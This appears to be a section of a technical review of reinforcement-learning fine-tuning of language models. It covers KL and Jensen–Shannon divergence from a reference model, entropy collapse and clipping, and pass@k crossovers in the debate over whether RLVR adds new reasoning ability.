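In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to hallucinate less, using signals from the model's internal activations as the reward. They then compared the trained model with the original on test questions from Longfact++, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. The original model, which served as the reference, was already instruction-tuned.

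*Closing the Loop* (2026) used RL to train looped language models, which pass the text through the same layers several times. It tracked the KL from the reference policy during training on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

| Run | Reference | Text | Reported KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, supported claims | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Tuned model's answers to Longfact++ | 0.015 per token |
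| Prasad and colleagues, unsupported claims | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Tuned model's answers to Longfact++ | 0.019 per token |
| *Closing the Loop*, GSM8K | Run's starting policy | GSM8K training problems | 0.013 at first, 0.084 at the end |
| *Closing the Loop*, MATH | Run's starting policy | MATH training problems | 0.003 at most |
| *Closing the Loop*, low learning rate | Run's starting policy | Training problems, four runs | About 0.0002 |

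Prasad and colleagues also measured KL divergence in the other direction, on the original model's answers, and got 0.013 for supported claims and 0.017 for unsupported ones. Neither the direction nor which model wrote the text made much difference here. All four figures cover only the words that state factual claims. If the rest of the text diverged as much, a 1,000-token answer would be at least 13 nats from the reference, and best-of-*n* would need more than a million samples to reach the same divergence.

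The visible change was much smaller than this suggests. Without the accompanying system for correcting claims, the tuned model hallucinated 10 percent less than the original. Its scores on standard benchmarks were about the same, and a judge model preferred its answers in 50.9 percent of 999 paired comparisons.

The *Closing the Loop* figures show why the unit matters. If 0.084 is an average per token, a 200-token solution has a KL of about 17 nats from the reference. If it is the total for a whole solution, the policy moved less than it would by picking the better of two samples.

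Only the GSM8K run in the table both moved noticeably and succeeded. *Closing the Loop* proposes a rising KL, together with a gradient that doesn't fade, as an early sign that a run may lead to improvement. In the four runs with a learning rate of one in a million, the KL stayed near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps, whatever the starting checkpoint or task. One of these runs started from the pretraining checkpoint, so its KL directly measures distance from the pretrained prior. That distance is close to zero because the steps were too small, so it isn't evidence about whether the model would have stayed close to the prior if the steps had been large enough for the reward to change it.

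## Next-token distributions: where they shift and what entropy records

Since the same sequence-level KL can come from a few drastic choices or from many slight ones, researchers also give two models the same preceding text and compare their next-token distributions at each position. The result is a token-level divergence for every position. The per-token KL that adds up to the sequence-level figure would serve here, but *Sparse but Critical*, a study by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. It compares each distribution with the average of the two:

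$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

The JS divergence is the same in both directions. It lies between 0 and log 2 (0.69 nats), which it reaches when the two distributions share no tokens. It stays finite when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other uses, which often happens after top-p truncation. In the film-review example, the tuned model gives "good", "fine" and "poor" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The JS divergence is 0.07 nats, while the KL is 0.25 in one direction and 0.33 in the other.

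### Most positions barely change

The Qwen team compared the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it with RLVR. One came from the DAPO recipe, which has no KL penalty. The other came from SimpleRL, a project that used the older algorithm GRPO with tighter constraints on the updates. Each tuned model wrote 32 answers to every problem in the 2024 AIME, and the team computed the next-token distributions of the tuned model and the pretrained model at every position. The divergence between the two distributions was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions for the DAPO model and at more than 98 percent for the SimpleRL model.

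The team computed these values after top-p truncation with *p* = 0.7, which can hide or exaggerate a difference. If the base model gives a token probability 0.71 and the tuned model gives it 0.99, both truncated distributions put all their probability on that token and the divergence is zero. In the film-review example, truncation raises the JS divergence from 0.07 to 0.22, because the tuned model then always writes "good" while the reference picks evenly between "good" and "poor". The team still found the same sparse pattern when they estimated the full distributions. They also found it on the 2025 AIME, on graduate-level science questions, and in models built on Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3-8B.

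SFT changed far more positions. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B for five epochs on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The divergence was higher along the whole response, and the tuned model more often favored tokens to which the base model had assigned low probability. The team concludes that sparsity is not a general feature of fine-tuning. However, their comparison can't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of the text being imitated, because another model wrote the SFT examples. A model trained to imitate its own correct answers might change much less.

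On average, the divergence in the RLVR models is highest at the start of a response, falls through the middle and rises slightly at the end. The team links the early peak to choosing an approach, and the late rise to formatting the answer and deciding to stop. Individual responses vary widely around this average, and isolated spikes can occur anywhere in the text.

The kind of token only roughly predicts where these spikes occur, and the surrounding text matters more. Numerals and operators dominate the positions with low divergence, while function words and reasoning terms are common where it is high. But "the" is among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions even though most of its occurrences have low divergence.

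The change stays concentrated in a minority of positions as training continues. The team took checkpoints from a DAPO run on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B and computed their distributions on the final model's answers. The divergence grew throughout the run, fastest at the 95th and 99th percentiles, while most positions did not shift.

### The new favorites were already candidates

The team then looked only at positions where the JS divergence exceeded 0.1. Even there, the tuned model and the base model had the same most probable token about 30 percent of the time. The tuned model's top token was among the base model's top three over 80 percent of the time for DAPO and over 90 percent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 percent of the DAPO model's top tokens had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

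RL on these models thus mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible under the base model. This is consistent with RL learning from the model's own samples, but it is weaker evidence that RL could do nothing else. Both recipes rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, some of which the base model could already solve, so there was little need to promote unlikely tokens. Rewarding something the base model rarely writes would be a harder test of whether RL is limited to reordering. *Sparse but Critical* also cautions that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter for accuracy, because they are more frequent in the stronger DAPO model.

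### Swapping tokens between two models

To test whether the few divergent positions account for the gain in accuracy, the team generated each response with both models, a method they call cross-sampling. The primary model generates the text, but wherever the JS divergence between the models exceeds a threshold (0.03 to 0.1 in the Qwen2.5-32B experiments), the other model supplies the next token. The primary model then continues from that token.

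In forward cross-sampling, the base model is the primary model, which writes the text, and the tuned model supplies substitute tokens. Reverse cross-sampling switches these roles. The team also capped the number of substitutions and let the primary model finish alone, to plot accuracy against how many tokens were replaced. The table shows how many substitutions it took to roughly match the other model's accuracy.

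| Test | Primary model | Tokens from | Swaps per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 26% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 45% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 13 | 1.5% | 5% | over 14% |
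| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 31 | 4.7% | 13% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | DAPO | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

These counts exclude cases where both models picked the same token. Including them raises the 38 swaps to 75 and the 280 to 410. On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 borrowed tokens did slightly better than SimpleRL itself, although with 960 responses per setting, a gap of one or two points could be noise.

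Full recovery in the forward direction is partly built into the method. Once the program has replaced every token above the threshold, the mixed model differs from the tuned one only at positions where their predictions are close. The team proves a version of this for KL: if the threshold is ε, the mixed policy's sequence-level KL from the tuned model is at most ε times the expected number of untouched positions. The experiment also shows how few swaps are needed. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps, and even the first few had a measurable effect.

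A simpler explanation for the reverse result alone is that inserting any other model's tokens might derail a long derivation, even though the base model's substitutes looked plausible to a human reader. The forward result counts against this explanation, because there the inserted tokens improved the answers.

Cross-sampling shows that a small average divergence can accompany a large change in behavior. Suppose there are two methods for solving a problem and only one works. The base model opens with the working method 10 percent of the time and the tuned model 90 percent of the time, and after the opening the two models are identical. Accuracy rises from 10 to 90 percent. The sequence-level KL is 1.76 nats, all of it at one position, so the average over a 1,000-token response is 0.0018 nats per token. That is about a tenth of what Prasad and colleagues measured for factual answers whose quality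 had hardly changed. KL measures how much the probabilities moved at each choice, but not how much of the answer depends on that choice.

The team also tried to use these findings in training by running DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with more weight on the tokens whose distributions were changing most. This raised the average score on three competitions from 42.5 to 45.1, but giving more weight to the tokens changing least raised it to 44.9. Since opposite weightings helped about equally, the experiment adds little evidence that the divergent tokens are the important ones.

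### What entropy measures

Entropy describes how spread out a single distribution is. For the next token after a given prefix it is

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and largest if all tokens are equally likely. The quantity $e^{H}$ is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. In the film-review example, the reference has an entropy of 1.05 nats (about 2.9 tokens) and the tuned model 0.80 (about 2.2).

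*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages token entropies within each response, then across responses and prompts. Averaging over all tokens at once would give longer responses more weight. For example, if a 100-token response averages 0.5 nats per token and a 900-token response averages 0.1, the mean over responses is 0.30 and the mean over tokens is 0.14. The entropy logged for the same run can therefore differ by a factor of two depending on the averaging method.

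One can also define entropy over whole responses, as *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) does. By the same chain rule as for KL, it equals the expected sum of the token entropies, so it grows with length. If a model goes from 1,000 tokens at 0.25 nats each to 5,000 tokens at 0.05 nats each, its average entropy per token falls by four fifths, but its whole-response entropy stays the same.

High entropy often marks a place where the text could go several ways. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds it consistently at words that connect reasoning steps, such as "first", "because" and "however". But high entropy does not necessarily mark an important decision. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites a warning that most high-entropy tokens have nothing to do with planning.

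### Why RL usually lowers entropy

In many RLVR runs, entropy falls early and ends near zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, and the average token entropy dropped from about 0.25 nats to almost zero, falling sharply in the first 50 steps. GRPO normally makes several updates on each batch of responses, so the later updates use slightly outdated samples. Entropy collapsed in much the same way with only one update per batch, so the outdated samples were not the main cause.

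Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trace the fall to a covariance. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token and converts the logits into probabilities. If a small update changes the logit of token *a* by $\Delta z_a$, the entropy at that position changes by about

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big)$$

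The usual algorithms change a token's logit in proportion to its advantage, the amount by which its response's reward exceeded the group's average. Entropy therefore falls when rewarded tokens tend to be already probable. In the tuned film-review model, raising the logit of "good" by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.03 nats, while raising the logit of "poor" by the same amount increases entropy by about 0.015 nats. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between tokens' log-probability and advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training.

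The formula that Xu and colleagues use puts the dividing line at a probability of $e^{-H}$, which is 0.45 in the example. Rewarding a token above this line lowers entropy, and so does penalizing a token below it. Rewarding a token below the line or penalizing one above it raises entropy. (The formula treats each logit as a separate parameter, whereas in a real network one change to the weights moves many logits together.)

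Changes in entropy can therefore help indicate whether the reward agrees with the prior. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that the policy becomes more peaked when likely responses tend to earn the reward, and flatter when unlikely ones do. Entropy should then fall from the first step if the reward agrees with what the pretrained model already preferred. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a matching result for a simplified model of training in which a policy chooses among solution strategies. The entropy over strategies rises and then falls if and only if the more successful strategies start with too little probability. So if developers permuted a reward to favor something the prior makes unlikely, they might see entropy rise before falling.

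Collapse also makes later learning harder. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance of the rewards within a group of *g* responses as

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]=p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

where *p* is the policy's chance of success on the problem and a response earns either 1 or 0. With 16 responses the variance is 0.23 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.009 at *p* = 0.99. A policy that always gives the same answer has a variance of zero, so in the worst case it stays stuck on a wrong one.

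### How clipping changes entropy

The usual clipping range keeps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one roughly between 0.8 and 1.2. The upper limit mostly restrains low-probability tokens, and because raising their probability increases entropy, the limit adds to the entropy collapse.

The DAPO recipe raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, a change known as clip-higher. A token's probability then needs at least 16 rounds to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, instead of 22. Xu and colleagues found that tokens that hit the upper limit tended to have updates that would have raised entropy, while those that hit the lower limit tended to have updates that would have lowered it. Raising the upper limit therefore lets more of the entropy-raising updates through.

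*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of clipping by making the reward random. It proves that, under certain conditions, the lower clipping limit still raises entropy and the upper limit still lowers it. Entropy can therefore change substantially even when the reward contains no information.

The choice of limit also affects where the model moves. *Sparse but Critical* compares DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with limits of 1.2 and 1.28. With the tighter limit, fewer positions diverged noticeably from the base model, but the most affected positions diverged more, and the tuned model was more certain there. With the looser limit, training more often overrode predictions the base model had been confident about.

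Other methods act on entropy more directly. Cui and colleagues propose Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which clip the updates of the tokens with the highest covariance or apply a KL penalty to those tokens. Verma describes Clip-Cov as a targeted fix that lets all other tokens train normally. Xu and colleagues instead rescale the entropy-lowering and entropy-raising updates so that they cancel. If the former add up to 3 units in a batch and the latter to 1, their method halves the former and multiplies the latter by 1.5. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) varies the clipping thresholds during training so that entropy follows a planned course, such as a rise and then a fall. In runs like these, the entropy curve mostly reflects the developers' settings, so it shouldn't be used to infer how strongly the reward acted on the prior.

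### Does performance depend on entropy?

Cui and colleagues fitted one equation to the relation between entropy *H* and performance *R* on the test problems:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The positive constants *a* and *b* come from fitting a run's data. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes *a* as the efficiency with which training converts entropy into performance. Performance reaches its ceiling of *b* − *a* when entropy reaches zero. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.8, for example, accuracy is 31 percent at an entropy of 0.5 nats and 47 percent at 0.1, and the ceiling is 50 percent. Cui and colleagues conclude that RL improves performance by using up entropy and that the improvement stops when no entropy is left.

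According to Leon Ericsson's summary of the work (2025), the experiments covered eleven models from four families and three RL algorithms, all without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the way through training, entropy had fallen by 73 percent and the models had made 76 percent of their eventual gain.

The fit is weaker evidence for a tradeoff than it looks. If accuracy keeps rising and entropy keeps falling during a run, a smooth curve will connect the two even if neither causes the other. The exponential form is also hard to confirm at low entropy, where $e^{H}$ is close to $1 + H$. Between zero and 0.25 nats, the range Xu and colleagues observed, a straight line would fit almost as well.

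A better test is to change the entropy and see whether performance follows. Cui and colleagues did this with their own methods. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for their code, gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
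| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

After entropy in the GRPO baseline had leveled off, entropy with KL-Cov was still over ten times as high. The KL-Cov model also performed better, so the constants fitted to one training method don't set a performance ceiling for another. Cui and colleagues present their equation as a law for runs without any intervention on entropy.

Raising entropy indiscriminately has been much less useful. *DyJR* (2026) adds a standard token-entropy bonus to GRPO, in a single configuration, and gets an average accuracy of 29.7 percent, against 29.8 without it. The paper's proposed method, which preserves probability on recently successful responses, reaches 34.1 percent. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which studies RLVR with very few training examples, reports that maximizing entropy often made the text incoherent. Several other methods it tested kept entropy at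 moderate levels but still performed much worse than the method the paper proposes.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares six training objectives at two model sizes and finds that average token entropy doesn't consistently rank them by reasoning performance. One reason is that failed responses had higher entropy than successful ones. For example, if failures average 0.4 nats per token and successes 0.1, raising the success rate from 10 to 50 percent lowers the overall average from 0.37 to 0.25, even with no change in the entropy of either kind of response. Part of an entropy drop that looks like a tradeoff for accuracy may therefore come from the model failing less often.

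Liu revises the equation itself. In his model the gap to the best achievable performance is

$$b-R\approx a_\kappa\,e^{H/\kappa}$$

where κ describes how crowded the field of nearly optimal strategies is: the number of strategies within a distance *g* of the best one grows as $g^{\kappa}$. With κ = 1 this is the equation of Cui and colleagues. With κ = 2, halving the gap costs twice as much entropy. Liu's simulations recover the predicted exponents to within 3 percent, but they contain no language model, so it's an open question how well the revised law describes real runs. He also credits concurrent work with a proof that the relation stops being exponential at the end of training.

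I think the original equation is a good summary of how uncorrected GRPO-style runs behave, but the intervention results make it doubtful that every model has a fixed amount of entropy to use up.

### Why entropy is not a distance

Entropy is computed from a single model's distribution, so it doesn't measure how far that model has moved from another. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training swaps them. The entropy is 0.33 nats before and after, although the other answer is now the more likely one and the KL divergence between the two distributions is 1.76 nats.

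Lowering the sampling temperature can also reduce entropy sharply, without any training. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. In the tuned film-review model, a temperature of 0.5 turns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.35 nats. The weights and the order of the tokens stay the same. Two models' entropies are therefore comparable only if both are computed at the same temperature, preferably over the full distribution.

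Even when the weights do change, a fall in entropy does not show that training used a task reward. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model only for low average token entropy. The method uses no correct answers but, according to the title, still improves reasoning. A model that becomes more certain of its first choice will often do better if that choice was already good. Such a run shows what the prior contained, but little about how the model would respond to a different task.

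The two quantities are nonetheless related. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, propose an SFT method that skips the tokens with the highest entropy and those with the highest KL from a reference model. They call the two sets largely complementary because the overlap divided by the union is about 0.50. But the sets are of equal size, so about two thirds of the tokens in each are also in the other. Uncertain positions are thus a reasonable first guess for where a model has moved, but many shifts occur elsewhere. DAPO, for example, changed a good number of Qwen2.5-32B's low-entropy predictions.

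### Token entropy and the diversity of responses

Token entropy reflects variation in wording as well as in substance, so a drop in it doesn't necessarily mean that a model's answers have become less diverse in substance, though it is often read that way. Suppose one model solves a problem by one of two methods, chosen with equal probability at the first token, and then writes a fixed text of 1,000 tokens. Its average token entropy is 0.0007 nats. A second model always uses the same method but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at 100 places in a text of the same length. Its average is 0.07 nats, a hundred times as high, although it has only one method of finding a solution.

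One remedy is semantic entropy, which groups responses by meaning before measuring uncertainty. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* explains that this removes differences in wording at the level of the answer. If a model replies "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" equally often, the entropy over the exact texts is 1.10 nats, but the semantic entropy is zero. However, grouping by final answer would count two different proofs of the same mathematical result as one response.

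*DyJR* avoids the problem in a task where the model translates questions into database queries. The experimenters built several families of solutions, gave each its own prefix, and counted how many families appeared in 32 responses to a question. This measures variety directly, but only for families labeled in advance. For ordinary mathematics, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* uses another model to judge the reasoning.

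Token entropy and the variety of strategies can move in opposite directions. In a simulation by Liu, entropy over strategies falls from 2.77 to 2.14 nats while token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27. The policy concentrates on fewer strategies but varies its text more within those that remain. For real models, *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* cites a 2025 result by Wu and colleagues that token entropy and the diversity of answers can diverge under RLVR.

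Measuring entropy over whole responses instead of tokens does not fully solve the problem. *The Illusion of Diversity* notes that invalid chains of reasoning vastly outnumber valid ones, and that whole-response entropy does not distinguish between them. A policy can therefore gain entropy mainly by making more kinds of mistakes. For exploration in mathematics, the useful quantity is the spread over correct solutions, and the evidence suggests that training narrows it. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, every trained model that could be measured had a narrower range of correct solution types. However, the finding rests on restricted sets of prompts, and the judging model may have misclassified some solutions.

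A model with low entropy can still be able to solve a wide range of problems. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion* compares checkpoints given different amounts of SFT before RL. Before RL, each checkpoint solved 90 to 93 percent of the test problems at least once in 64 attempts. Entropy collapsed in some of the later RL runs, and the models then produced correct solutions less often. The paper attributes this to a lower probability of sampling those solutions, because the set of problems the models could solve with enough attempts shrank much less.

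## Pass@k: which problems a model can still or newly solve

Entropy can collapse while a model stays able to solve nearly as many problems as before, so researchers also count solved problems directly. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and the pass@k of a test set is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model's coverage is the set of problems it solves within a stated number of attempts.

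Since *p* is unknown, evaluators draw *n* answers to each problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* correct ones and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the share of sets of *k* answers, chosen from the *n*, that contain no correct one. With ten answers, two of them correct, there are 252 ways to choose five. Of these sets, 56 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 0.67. This method gives estimates that are too low on average, because underestimating *p* raises the computed chance that all *k* answers are wrong by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. The estimator with the ratio is unbiased. When *k* equals *n*, it is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

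A large *k* brings out solutions that a model rarely writes:

| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.025 | 0.34 |

The ranking of two models can therefore reverse as *k* grows, which researchers call a crossover. Suppose a test has two problems, which the reference model solves 40 percent and 1 percent of the time. Training changes these rates to 90 percent and 0.01 percent. Pass@1 rises from 0.21 to 0.45, but pass@256 falls from 0.96 to 0.51. The reference model scores higher from *k* = 6 onward.

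### Sharpening or expansion?

Crossovers became the main evidence in a dispute over whether RLVR gives a model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions that other researchers had trained with RLVR on mathematics. The trained versions led at *k* = 1, but the pretrained models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with images, although the reference models there had already been instruction-tuned.

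Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR sharpens the pretrained model, increasing the frequency of solutions it could already write and losing some others. On the 2024 AIME, the pretrained model could also solve nearly every problem that the tuned model solved. It also gave high probability to the tuned model's responses, though the team checked this on only two problems. Falling entropy explains part of the lost coverage. When the team raised the tuned model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the pretrained model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the pretrained model's. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses had higher pass@k than its pretrained starting point over the whole curve.

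*When pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) describes two replies to this view. The developers of ProRL, Nvidia's recipe for prolonged RL on varied tasks, argue that longer training does expand what a model can solve. Wen and colleagues criticize the metric because it gives full credit for a correct final answer reached through bad reasoning.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the first reply using ProRL's own models. They compared each tuned model with its reference model on each problem, drawing thousands of answers to most problems (256 for OLMo-2-1B). The table counts the problems that each model solved at least once.

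| Tuned model | Both solve | Only tuned | Only reference | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. Some problems would be gained and lost even if one sampled the same model twice, since a problem with a success rate near 1/*n* may or may not be solved in *n* attempts. These chance gains and losses should be about equal, so chance could explain the difference between Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses, but not the much larger one between ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses. The ProRL comparison starts from a distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so it doesn't measure coverage relative to a pretrained prior.

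The totals combine very different tasks. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL solved 96 percent of the problems at the first attempt and its reference model solved 12 percent, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28 percent at the first attempt and the reference model 4 percent, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had solved 30 percent and the reference model 40 percent. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried, as its developers would predict. Long training can therefore help a model solve more problems within a practical number of attempts on some tasks, even though this model lost more problems than it gained overall.

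### How much of the reference's score is luck?

Given enough attempts, a model will sometimes guess the right answer, and a reference model with more varied answers has more chances to do so. Guessing matters most when few answers are possible. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 uniform guesses would include the right answer to a given problem with probability 0.9997. Wu and colleagues allowed that many attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, where ProRL's reference solved 93.3 percent of the problems and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3 percent. The exam has 30 problems, so the gap is three problems, which a few lucky guesses could explain. Wu and colleagues also found that every tuned model they examined gave more concentrated answers than its reference, which left it fewer chances to guess correctly.

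At smaller budgets, luck seems to matter less. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved, those with a success rate below 5 percent. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the pretrained model's 25 such problems and 23 of the tuned model's 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. In these small samples, the pretrained model's rare successes were about as likely as the tuned model's to rest on valid reasoning. Crossovers also appeared in programming, which is further evidence against the luck explanation because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass every unit test.

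### When is a crossover statistically supported?

Both sides of the dispute treated the crossing of the plotted curves as established. Yang points out that the curves cross only if the tuned model's true pass@k is higher than the base model's at some small *k* and lower at some larger one. Separate error bars at each *k* can't show this, because estimates at neighboring values of *k* reuse the same answers and rise and fall together.

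Yang therefore works with the difference

$$D(k)=\text{pass@}k^{\text{tuned}}-\text{pass@}k^{\text{reference}}$$

and computes it on the same problems for both models, which removes the variation from some problems being harder than others for everyone. To see how far chance could move the whole curve, Yang simulates 4,000 noise curves. Each simulation gives every problem one random weight and applies it to that problem's deviation from the average at every *k*. Because a problem keeps its weight along the whole curve, the simulated curves have the same correlations between neighboring points as the data. They determine how wide a band around the estimated curve has to be to contain the entire true curve with 95 percent confidence. A crossover has support only if the band lies fully above zero at some *k* and fully below zero at a larger one. A second, one-sided test looks only for a loss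 at any *k*.

Yang applied both tests to nine public RLVR checkpoints on 1,000 mathematics problems, with answer limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Only one checkpoint showed a supported crossover, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. The nine included four SimpleRL-Zoo models that had been central to Yue and colleagues' case, and the curves for these four all cross visibly, at values of *k* between 25 and 74. The one that passed was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whose band fell below zero from *k* = 114 by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

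The other crossovers may still be real despite these results. The 32-billion-parameter SimpleRL model trailed by an estimated 2.1 points at *k* = 128, with a p-value of 0.050 before correction. For ProRL at the 16,000-token limit, Yang calculates that even 256 answers to each of 1,000 problems would have given only a 21 percent chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size.

Adding problems makes a loss much easier to detect than adding answers per problem does, because extra answers reduce the sampling noise on each problem but not the differences between problems. In simulations based on another model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, a test with 4,000 problems and 128 answers each detected a loss 88 percent of the time under a strict threshold. A test with the same total number of answers, but 1,000 problems and 512 answers each, detected it 49 percent of the time. By this standard, the AIME's 30 problems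 are far too few to settle whether two curves cross.

### Token limits can create or hide a crossover

Evaluators cap the length of an answer, and an answer that reaches the cap before giving a result counts as wrong. If one model writes longer answers than the other, the cap costs it more. Yang sampled DeepScaleR-1.5B and its reference, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

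| Token limit | Reference answers cut off | Tuned answers cut off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | Curves do not cross |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Curves cross at *k* = 27, without support |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Supported crossover |

The lowest limit hid a crossover here by turning some of the reference's correct solutions into failures. It also exaggerated the gain from training. DeepScaleR's lead at *k* = 1 was 19 points at that limit and about 8 at the two higher ones.

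A token limit can also put the tuned model at a disadvantage. On programming problems with an 8,000-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat their reference at the first attempt, and neither showed a supported loss. A 2,000-token limit cut off half of the reference's answers and 61 to 82 percent of the tuned models' answers, and both tuned models fell behind at every *k* up to 64. A published pass@k comparison is therefore hard to interpret without the token limit and the share of each model's answers that were cut off.

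For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set, and allowed about 32,000 tokens. Each model generated 128 answers to every problem.

| Tuned model | Lead at *k* = 1 | Lead at *k* = 128 | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes, first loss between *k* = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, first loss between *k* = 12 and 63 |
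| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The two small tuned models lead the reference at small k but fall behind it at large k, while the two larger ones show no supported loss. The 1.5B reference still ran out of tokens in 7.8 percent of its answers, compared with less than 1 percent for the tuned models. These cut-offs lower the reference's score, which makes the tuned models' losses at large k look smaller than they are, so they can't explain those losses. They could have inflated the leads at small k, but DeepScaleR's crossover was still supported when Yang counted up to 83 percent of the reference's cut-off failures as correct. Model size is only one possible reason the small and large pairs differ, since the 7B models were also trained differently.

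### Problems that lock onto a wrong answer

When *k* equals the number of answers drawn per problem, the difference between the two models' pass@k scores is the number of problems gained minus the number lost, divided by the total. On the 1,060 competition problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL each lost 33 (3.1 percent) that their reference model had solved and gained about a dozen. In other pairs whose curves cross, the lost problems, which Yang calls "locked", make up around 2 percent of the test.

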